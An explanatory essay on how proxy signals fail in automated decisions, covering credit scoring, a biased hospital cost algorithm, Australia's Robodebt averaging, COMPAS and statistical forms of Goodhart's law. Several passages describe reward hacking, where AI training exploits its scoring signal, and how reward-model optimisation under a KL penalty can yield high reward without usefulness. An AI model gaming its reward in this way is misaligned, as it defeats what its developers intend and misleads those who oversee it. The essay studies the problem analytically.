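# How Proxy Signals Are Exploited in Automated High-Stakes Decisions

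## What proxy signals are and who can exploit them

A proxy signal, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to observe. A test score stands in for what a student knows, and a credit score stands in for the chance that a borrower will repay. Computer systems now use proxies to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare payment, medical treatment or bail. Some of these systems are simple formulas, and others are machine-learning models, which derive their formulas from records of past cases. Both kinds share a weakness that economists and social scientists described decades ago. A proxy can stop tracking what it stands in for once it is used to make decisions.

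Lending based on phone data is one such system. In many developing countries, lenders cannot check an applicant's credit history because none exists, but the applicant's phone holds a detailed record of calls and messages. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes lenders that turn this record into a credit score, relying on earlier findings that patterns of phone use can predict repayment.

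The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay. Repayment is the *target*, the outcome the decision should track, but the lender cannot observe it on the day of the application. Phone use is the *proxy*. The *decision rule* is the formula or model that converts phone records into a score, and the score into a loan or a refusal. The applicant is the *decision-subject*. The lender is the *decision-maker*, a term that also covers a software firm that designs the rule or a bank that buys and runs it.

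Suppose that past borrowers who made more outgoing calls repaid their loans more often. Calling doesn't itself repay a loan, but people with steady work may make more calls and also have the money to repay. If so, the pattern lasts only as long as people keep making calls for the same reasons. An applicant who learns that calls raise the score and spends an evening phoning friends will look like a better borrower without being any more likely to repay. Björkegren and colleagues, who tested decision rules on phone users in Kenya, trace the problem to the assumption in standard statistical methods that the relation between behaviour and outcome stays the same. Here the lender fitted its model to people who had no reason to make calls to raise a score, then applied it to people who do.

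Decision-makers cannot do without proxies. In the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist who studies how proxies go wrong, said that nobody can look into students' heads, so any judgement of what they know has to rest on incomplete information. A loan officer who judges an applicant by their handshake and shoes is also using proxies.

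### Where a proxy enters a system

The phone records are the model's *features*, the inputs it receives for each new applicant. These are the proxies most people think of, and the ones applicants can change.

The training data contains another proxy. To fit a model, the lender needs past cases with a known result, so it has to define "will repay" as something it can record, such as whether each borrower cleared the loan within ninety days. This measure only approximates the target. Someone who pays on day ninety-five counts as a failure, and someone who clears the debt by taking out a worse loan elsewhere counts as a success. More data and a better algorithm will make the model predict the measure more accurately, but that helps only to the extent that the measure was a good choice. This proxy can mislead the lender even if every applicant is honest.

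Now suppose the lender hands more of the work to a system that learns by trial and error. The system varies loan sizes, fees and reminder messages, records the results, and shifts towards whatever raises a number the lender has chosen, such as the fees collected each month. Machine-learning researchers call this number the *reward*. In the University of Bonn interview, Braganza described an AI system's mathematical objective as a proxy by definition, because it is a measurable substitute for what people really want the system to do. Here, the system may drift towards customers who repeatedly pay late, because they generate the most fees.

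The distinction between a recorded outcome and a reward is somewhat blurred, because fitting a model to old records also means maximising a score for how closely it fits them. But those records stay fixed during training, whereas a system can raise its reward through what it does next.

It helps to consider each of these places separately, because fixing one doesn't fix the others. For example, a lender could use only features that no applicant can fake and still train a model on a badly chosen outcome.

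### Who can exploit one

Decision-subjects are the most obvious people who can exploit proxy signals. They can change their features, for example by making extra calls or leaving something off a form. They are *gaming* the rule when they do this to get a decision they would not otherwise deserve and the target does not change.

Decision-makers can also exploit a proxy for their own organisation's target, because others judge them by numbers. If investors judge a credit manager at a lender by the share of loans in default, the manager can extend overdue loans so that few of them ever count as defaults. Public officials can be in the same position. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how governments evaluate their programmes, observed in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that, in the political climate of the United States, an evaluation of a programme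 becomes an evaluation of the agency and its directors. Such officials have reason to care about the figure itself, apart from what it is supposed to measure.

The training process is the remaining party that can exploit a proxy signal. "Exploit" here describes a result and doesn't imply intention. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in whatever direction raises its score. It strengthens a shortcut that raises the score because the calculation includes only the score, not what the designers intended. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system in training exploits its scoring signal this way. Some systems may also internally represent how their designers score them, but reward hacking can occur without this.

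In the University of Bonn interview, Braganza draws a parallel with peacocks' tails. According to one theory, a large tail was at first a useful sign of a healthy male, and peahens came to prefer it. Their preference then drove tails to grow, without any peacock intending to deceive, until the burden of carrying them outweighed the advantage in mating.

The key quantity for all three parties is *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard people, institutions or a training process push to raise the proxy. The remedies differ. The threat of a penalty may deter an applicant, and an outside audit may catch a manager who hides bad loans. Neither deters a training run, so its designers have to change the reward or limit how far the system can pursue it.

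### Goodhart's law and its relatives

The best-known name for the general problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many of them targeted the growth of a monetary aggregate, which is a total such as cash plus certain kinds of bank deposit. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, recalled in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that each country tended to pick the aggregate that had shown the most stable relation to national income in money terms, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down.

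An early example comes from Britain, where the Bank of England relied on equations to predict how much money people and firms would want to hold. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, calls these equations "spectacularly wrong in 1972". In a history of the law's wordings, McIntyre (2000) quotes one reason for such failures, which is that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. A bank that faces a limit on one kind of deposit can offer customers a similar product that the limit doesn't cover.

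At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant it more or less as a joke. In *Goodhart's law* he calls it a throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also grants that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 would have weakened the old relations in any case. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the very aggregates that the central banks had chosen. That is suggestive evidence, though some of the pattern could have arisen without anyone reacting to the banks' choices. If a bank picks the aggregate with the best past record, part of that record was probably luck that would not continue.

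Most people now know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised this version in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities that drew on earlier work by Keith Hoskin about accountability. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that she was writing about examination results. Her wording is much broader than Goodhart's. It covers any measure, whether or not anyone has established a statistical regularity behind it, and it drops his cautious "tend to". Her use of "target" can also be confusing. She means the number that people try to hit, which is the proxy, whereas in decision systems the target is what that number is meant to measure.

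Campbell had made a similar claim before the Sydney conference. He presented a version of his 1976 paper in Hungary in May 1974, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that he arguably deserves credit for being first. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell spoke of these as two laws, and Goodhart's sentence lacks the second. His example was the share of crimes that a police department solves. Officers could corrupt the statistic by failing to record complaints. They could also distort the justice process itself by rewarding a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably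 not committed.

The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, gives a reason for what Goodhart had observed. People take government policy into account when they make choices. When the policy changes, they revise their choices, and the relations that economists estimated under the old policy no longer describe what people do. Lucas was criticizing the use of models fitted to past data to forecast the effects of a new policy. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart accepts that his own law contains the core of this argument but considers his law somewhat more general, because it also covers how the authorities behave. After announcing a goal, they often want to show that they have met it, and they may ignore manipulation of the figures by the firms they regulate.

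Manheim and Garrabrant note that all of these began as specific claims and that later writers broadened Goodhart's law, perhaps until its meaning became ambiguous. The narrower reading, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control, is more useful for automated decisions. Goodhart himself has applied the law to this field. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies prediction models trained on clean data whose inputs people later manipulate, at some cost to themselves, because the models are used to judge them. The lender's phone score fits that description.

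The qualifier "tend to" is warranted. Braganza and his co-authors looked for the same pattern across economics, biology, education and AI. He told the University of Bonn that using a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from its goal, but that this pressure need not make the proxy useless. Competition is one check he mentions, since a firm will not stay in business for long if its internal performance figures lead it to make unusable products.

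### What high stakes add

These problems also arise in minor decisions, such as when a music service relies on a proxy for a listener's taste and misjudges it. High stakes make them worse, most obviously because people have more to gain by manipulating the signal.

Campbell compared Chicago's voting figures with its census figures. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people in the region distrusted the voting figures and widely trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had until recently made little use of census data. He admitted that his evidence for the law was "predominantly anecdotal", and this is only one comparison. Still, it suggests that how people use a number is a better guide to whether it can be trusted than the safeguards around it.

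Credit scoring gives ordinary borrowers the same incentive. Björkegren and colleagues estimated from a quick web search that more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score". They also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. It is unclear whether this counts as gaming, because people who save to impress a lender do end up with savings.

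High-stakes errors are also hard to undo. If the music service picks the wrong song, it can play a different one. But a family that could not borrow for an operation in March gains little from a corrected score in September, and a defendant whom a court wrongly kept in jail before trial does not get the weeks back. A decision-maker can let a rule fail and learn from the failure when the stakes are low, but when they are high, the failure can do lasting harm to decision-subjects.

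A decision-maker may learn of its mistakes late or never. A lender that turns someone away never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so its own data can't show which refusals were wrong. It discovers wrongful approvals only when the loans fall due. Other decision-makers can wait much longer. Björkegren and colleagues note that a social media platform may need years to learn that foreign actors gamed its content-ranking system. In the meantime, the decision-maker keeps applying the same rule to every new case, so a trick that worked for one applicant will work for the next, and those applicants' records may become training data for the next version of the model.

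## Proxies that fail before anyone exploits them

The lender's phone score goes wrong once applicants start making calls to raise it, but other proxies are wrong from the start, even when no one is trying to game them. Social scientists call this a problem of *construct validity*, which is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A construct is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as health or skill at a job. For example, a bathroom scale can measure weight precisely and still be a poor measure of fitness.

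Validity is easy to overlook in machine learning because developers usually test a model against the same kind of recorded outcome, called the *label*, that they trained it on. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor et al., 2023) gives examples from hiring, where the target is good performance but the label may be a sales representative's number of sales or a tutor's average client rating. If clients' ratings of tutors are biased, a model could predict them almost perfectly and still pick poor tutors.

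How much harm a poor label does depends on the kind of error in it. Write T for the target, Y for the label and e for the gap between them, so that Y = T + e. A well-fitted model predicts the average label among people who share the same inputs X:

E[Y | X] = E[T | X] + E[e | X]

If the gap is noise unrelated to X, the last term is the same for everyone, so the scores may all be too high or too low but still rank people correctly. If the gap varies with X, the model learns the gap along with the target.

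### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case of a bad label comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to a commercial algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, along with the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get such access. Health systems use the algorithm to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

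Ideally a hospital would pick the patients who would benefit most from the programme. That benefit is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developer used medical costs to measure need. The algorithm takes a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, and predicts the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

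The main sample covered 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, between 2013 and 2015. At the same score, the Black patients were sicker. Around the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

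Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the scores against actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. For a given number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. They had fewer planned specialist visits and hospital operations, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic, lower trust in the health system and doctors' biases. Leaving race out of the inputs did not correct the problem, because the inputs included past spending, which reflected the same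 shortfall in care.

Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. Given how ill they were, their share above the cut-off should have been even larger, but an auditor who only compared these percentages might also have been misled into thinking the programme favoured them.

To estimate how much larger, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is a benchmark that no working algorithm achieved. The swaps rely on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a hospital could not fully know in advance.

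A second experiment shows how much a developer could improve by changing the label. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on the rest. The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients each model scored highest, and how many of those patients were Black. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

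| Label the model predicts | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all three outcomes reasonably well, and a developer could defend any of the labels. But the choice of label can nearly double the share of Black patients in the group that gets help.

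Obermeyer and colleagues also took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

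The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of patients from each score band but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black, and the study found that this difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

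The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. People who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the count may understate how ill some Black patients were. If it does, the true gap is wider. The count also measures need rather than benefit, and the study did not test whether the neediest patients benefit most from the programme.

### Yearly income in place of fortnightly income

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong without any machine learning. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated system to find and recover overpaid welfare benefits. Murphy (2021) describes the system in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement for the scheme's victims. The law based each benefit payment on the recipient's income in that fortnight, which recipients reported every fortnight. To check those reports, the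 system took the tax office's record of a person's earnings over a longer period, spread them evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

An example shows how this creates a debt. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above $100. A casual worker at a beach hotel earns $1,600 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights of the busy season and claims nothing. The hotel then has no shifts for 13 fortnights, so she reports zero income and correctly receives $500 each fortnight.

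Her employer reports $20,800 to the tax office for the year. The system divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned $800 in each fortnight when she reported earning nothing. At that income, her benefit should have been $500 minus half of $700, which is $150. This produces an apparent overpayment of $350 a fortnight, or $4,550 over the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

A man who really did earn $800 every fortnight, hid it, and collected the full benefit in the same 13 fortnights as the hotel worker does owe $4,550. His yearly total is also $20,800, so nobody can distinguish the two from the tax record. Averaging would be harmless if everyone claimed all year and benefits fell at one constant rate from the first dollar earned to the last, because the errors in busy and quiet fortnights would then cancel out. The hotel worker received no benefit in the busy season, so no errors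 arose there to offset those in the quiet season.

When the system found a mismatch, it sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income. If they did not reply with enough evidence, it treated the average as their actual income. Many struggled to find payslips from years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people this way, and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but averaging alone could not prove it. The court declared such debts invalid where the government had no other evidence that the person earned a steady income.

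Murphy wrote that it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister that many recipients do not have a stable income. The government also kept the scheme going despite about 29 tribunal decisions, up to May 2017, that rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher quoted in ANU's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, said that experts had long known that recipients' earnings vary over the year. He also pointed out, in an article for Austaxpolicy, that other parts of the benefit system were designed to encourage irregular casual work.

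The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the scheme's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's 57 recommendations included asking the agencies to document the basis for the assumptions behind any future compliance measure, including the source of the data. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

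The tax record measured income over the wrong period, and protecting it from manipulation did not fix that. It was probably harder for recipients to falsify than the fortnightly reports it was supposed to check, because an employer supplied it. If officials had worried only about cheating, they might have thought it the better signal.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Even a valid label can mislead if earlier decisions determine who has one. A lender, for example, has repayment data only for the applicants it approved. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

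Suppose 1,000 people without payslips apply for loans. Loan officers interview them all and lend to the 200 who seem most reliable, of whom 180 repay. Of the 800 they turn away, 480 would have repaid. The repayment rate for the whole group would be 66%, but the lender's records show 90%. The lender trains a model on those records, which show that the borrowers had no payslips but not the impression they made in the interview, because nobody wrote it down. If the lender then replaces its officers with the model and approves everyone in the group, about a third of the loans will fail. Testing the model on past loans would not have revealed the problem, because the same officers chose those borrowers too.

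Wang and colleagues find this gap in several commercial and public systems. Upstart, an American lender, has repayment data only for people who received loans. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, trains its models on people the client company has already hired. A child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, draws on records of public services, so it has much less information about families who pay for private care.

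Earlier decisions can also change the outcomes that are recorded. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to need readmission. Doctors had been sending those patients to intensive care, which lowered their risk. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could go without intensive care, it would have withheld the care that kept these patients' risk low.

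More data of the same kind will not solve either problem. A lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses to find out whether they repay. Hospitals can't run a similar test for the asthma model, because they would have to withhold intensive care from sick patients.

### The argument against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use these problems to argue against a whole class of systems, which they call *predictive optimisation*. These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future, then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The care management algorithm belongs to this class, but Robodebt does not, because officials wrote its formula by hand and it made no predictions.

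They argue that, to be legitimate, a system must at least deliver what its developers promised. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has tolerated them on that basis.

The next premise is that each promise fails. Invalid labels, selective data and the difficulty of predicting people's lives all undermine accuracy. Epic, a large health software company, advertised a sepsis prediction tool with an accuracy score between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A later study of the tool in use found 0.63. Even an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A higher bail amount, for example, can itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend. Supporters of prediction tools compare some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but that comparison doesn't fit bail. A forecast is enough to decide about the umbrella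 because carrying one doesn't affect the rain.

The promised fairness has a mathematical limit. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same thing in both will generally produce more false alarms in one of them. The promised efficiency is also limited, because people need a way to challenge wrong decisions, and a serious appeals process takes up much of the staff time that automation was supposed to save. None of the systems that Wang and colleagues studied seemed to offer a satisfactory appeals process.

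They then argue that these flaws are inherent in the method rather than accidents of a few products. They trace each of seven flaws to a step that every developer must take, such as choosing a label. They also searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible applications, and checked eight of the most consequential for all seven flaws. They report some evidence for each of the 56 combinations of application and flaw, but in more than half the evidence is partial or circumstantial, which they attribute mainly to company secrecy and a lack of published research. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence still supports the claim that the flaws are common better than the claim that they are universal.

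The last premise is that developers cannot fix the flaws without giving up what made the approach attractive. For example, they could run experiments to learn which decisions actually help people, but these can take years and the results may not apply elsewhere. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify each one instead of leaving critics to expose its failures afterwards.

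People also decide by proxy, as when a judge sets bail based on the charge and the defendant's record. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and that traditional eligibility rules tend to be crude. They also allow that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative is worse. A tool that falls short of its maker's advertising can still make fewer harmful mistakes than the officials it replaces.

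The reply rebuts the case for a blanket ban, but it does not justify using any particular system. Justifying one requires comparing the tool with the people it would replace, using the real target or a measure closer to it than the label. An algorithm trained to predict costs will beat doctors at predicting costs, but that is little evidence that it is better at finding the sickest patients. Institutions also have options besides a model or an unaided official. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published rules or, where a resource is scarce, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

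The hospital study counts against the strongest form of the last premise. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable, and their new label reduced the measured bias by 84% without changing the rest of the system. The new label was still a proxy, so Wang and colleagues are right that some mismatch will remain, but the reduction is a large gain for the patients concerned. The fix was possible because the developer had written its proxy down as a label that others could test, whereas a doctor's private sense of who needs help is much harder to inspect or replace.

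### Wrong at rest or worse under pressure

An invalid proxy gives wrong decisions even when nobody is trying to influence it, whereas an exploitable proxy may work well at first and get worse as optimisation pressure grows. The hospital's cost label and Robodebt's averages were invalid, while the phone score may have been valid until applicants learned how it worked.

COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts use, has both faults. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but courts and police can record only arrests and reported crimes. Wang and colleagues point out that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods makes arrests a biased measure of crime. Two people who behave the same way can have different chances of arrest because of where they live. This error would remain even if every defendant answered every question truthfully.

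The tool also uses answers to a questionnaire, including one item that asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be "treated roughly or beaten up" to send them a message. Defendants can see which answer is safer, and the developer acknowledges that people can adapt their responses. It is less clear how many do, and Wang and colleagues rate the evidence of gaming in COMPAS as only partial.

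Each fault needs its own repair. A court could drop the questionnaire and use only verified records, which defendants can't change by answering differently, but the tool would still predict arrests rather than crimes. A perfect record of who commits crimes would make the label valid, but defendants could still slant their answers. The faults may also make each other worse. If most defendants learned to give the safe answers, the questionnaire would become less informative, and a model refitted to the new data would probably rely more on arrest history.

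## How selecting on a score separates it from its target

A proxy can be valid across a whole population and still mislead a decision-maker that accepts only the highest scorers. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the collapse of the statistical relationship between a target, or goal, and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their basic model, the decision-maker cannot see the goal (G), so it chooses a threshold and accepts every case whose proxy metric (M) reaches it.

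### Regressional: high scores are partly luck

In the *regressional* mechanism, a decision-maker who selects for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the target. The simplest model is

M = G + X

where X is random noise unrelated to G. People with a high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have been lucky.

Suppose an employer gives job applicants a test. An applicant's score is the sum of G, her skill, and X, everything else that affected the result on the day. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One applicant scores 4. Since G and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so her expected skill is 2. If she takes the test again, X will average 0 and her expected score will also be 2, so she will probably seem to have got worse even though her skill hasn't changed.

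If G has variance a, X has variance b, and both average zero, the general formula is

E[G | M = m] = m × a / (a + b)

The expected skill is a fraction of the score, equal to the square of the correlation between M and G. A score of 4 implies an expected skill of 3.2 if the noise has a quarter of the target's variance, but only 1 if the noise has three times the target's variance.

Health programmes that enrol people because they had a bad year have this problem. *Digital health tools and point solutions*, an article on measuring such programmes, gives the example of a vendor that enrols patients who have just had a heart attack or similar event, then compares their costs with the year before. Most of these patients' costs would have fallen anyway, so the vendor is likely to overstate its savings.

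A control group can separate the programme's effect from this natural fall. The review *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings* summarises a randomised trial by Finkelstein and colleagues of one such programme in Camden, New Jersey, which gave intensive support to adults with at least two hospital stays in the previous six months. Among 800 patients, the programme had no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days, perhaps partly because fewer than 30% of patients had both a home visit and a visit to a doctor's office. *Hotspotters Project*, the protocol for a Dutch trial, notes that regression to the mean has often left earlier studies of heavy users of care inconclusive. Its researchers plan to observe patients for two to eight months before treating them, to see how far their use of care falls without treatment.

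The employer can still benefit from selecting on the test. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that when a proxy is the target plus unrelated noise, pushing the proxy higher still improves the target on average under a wide range of assumptions. In the example, applicants who score 6 have an expected skill of 3, which is further below their score than before but still better than 2. The essay suggests that real harm comes from trade-offs, as when a factory judged by how many nails it makes produces tiny, useless ones.

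This objection is right about the simple model. The employer can correct for the disappointment by halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It loses out only if it takes the scores at face value, for example by paying a salary that suits a skill of 4.

### When a few errors are enormous

The objection is weaker if large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies. A normal variable exceeds 5 about 110 times less often than it exceeds 4, so a very high total most likely comes from a fairly high G together with a fairly high X. But if the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³, an error above 8 is only eight times rarer than one above 4, and a very high score usually results from a single huge error. Such noise is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

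Suppose a typing error adds 10 points to one test result in 1,000, regardless of the applicant's skill.

| Cut-off score | Average skill of those accepted, without typing errors | Average skill of those accepted, with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.04 |

At a cut-off of 6, about 99% of those accepted got in because of a typing error. But the errors lower the correlation between score and skill among all applicants only from 0.71 to 0.69, so an employer who checked the correlation would see little wrong. The example simplifies by making every error the same size, which means skill would matter again at cut-offs well above 10. Heavy-tailed noise has errors of every size, so raising the cut-off never removes their effect.

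Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that the error is independent of the target and that the target has a finite average. The error must also be *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something very large, one of them is almost always responsible. Finally, the target's tail must be thinner than the error's by more than a certain margin. Then, as the cut-off t rises,

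E[G | M ≥ t] → E[G]

People who pass an extremely high cut-off are no better on average than people picked at random. The proof divides the possible values of G into four ranges. For ordinary values, the chance of an error big enough to reach the cut-off barely depends on G, so passing is almost no evidence about G. In the other ranges, either G is extreme or G and the error are both moderately large, and these cases are too improbable to change the average.

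"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result. If the error is independent of the target, selection can't do worse than a lottery, because people with a higher target value need less luck to pass. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the average target value among those who pass grows without limit as the passing score rises.

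Kwa and colleagues are mainly concerned with the training of language models. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward, which is a score from another model that predicts human ratings. They subtract a penalty, based on KL divergence, for behaviour that differs too much from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help if the reward is heavy-tailed. A model could produce outputs with a reward above some huge number t only a fraction c/t of the time. This would add about c to its average reward, and however large c is, the penalty would shrink towards zero as t grew. The model could therefore earn an enormous average reward and be no more useful than before. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it.

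El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law "weak" if the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and "strong" if it becomes negative, so that further selection does damage. When the target and the noise are both normal, the correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly. When the target is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, the average target rises as selection tightens and then levels off. When the same target has power-law noise, a common heavy-tailed kind, the average target rises and then falls back to the population average. If the target also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is thicker, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the top scorers when the noise has the thinner tail.

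They also offer a rule of thumb for the smallest share of candidates a decision-maker can safely accept. It is roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and target across the whole population. With a correlation of 0.9 this share is nearly half, and with 0.99 it is 14%. Accepting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few proxies used to judge people come close to.

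This rule is too pessimistic as general advice. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula for normal noise, a decision-maker whose score has a 0.99 correlation with the target can select a fraction far smaller than one in a billion before the remaining correlation becomes a concern. Even in one of their power-law examples, the harm begins only at around the top one in four million. A decision-maker can't use the correlation alone to work out where the danger starts, because that also depends on the tails.

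The tails are also hard to learn about from a trial. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study systems that generate N candidates and keep the one with the highest score. They prove that the top 1% of scores has little effect on the result until N approaches 100, and the top 0.01% has little effect until N approaches 10,000. In their simulations, some heavy-tailed errors caused no decline with up to 512 candidates, although in theory a decline must come eventually. An employer who tries a test on 500 people therefore learns very little about the best scorer in 10,000.

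### When the errors depend on the target

Kwa and colleagues admit that their assumption of independent errors seems false in practice. They tested two publicly available reward models and found mostly thin tails, which should be safe if the errors are independent. But Gao and colleagues had already found in experiments that pushing a reward model's score too high made the results worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the target.

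Raising the cut-off on a credit score can reduce the share of approved borrowers who repay, even when good borrowers score higher on average. Suppose half of all applicants will repay, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of those who will default are also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because more of them have patchy records. With a cut-off of 1, 66% of approved borrowers repay. With a cut-off of 3, only 50% do, the same as if the lender approved applicants at random. With a cut-off of 4, the share falls to 26%.

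Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same pattern in systems that choose the highest-scoring of n answers. If correct answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ₂ and a larger standard deviation σ₂, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

n = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)]

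With the lending figures, this gives about 7. If the second standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, the result would be about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows that a small difference in spread can greatly change the safe amount of selection.

Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for targets with many possible values. If the noise is normal but varies most for the worst candidates, heavy selection picks candidates who are worse on average than the population. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the average target value of those selected falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, so the proxy looks equally accurate for everyone, but the error's tail is thicker where the target is worse.

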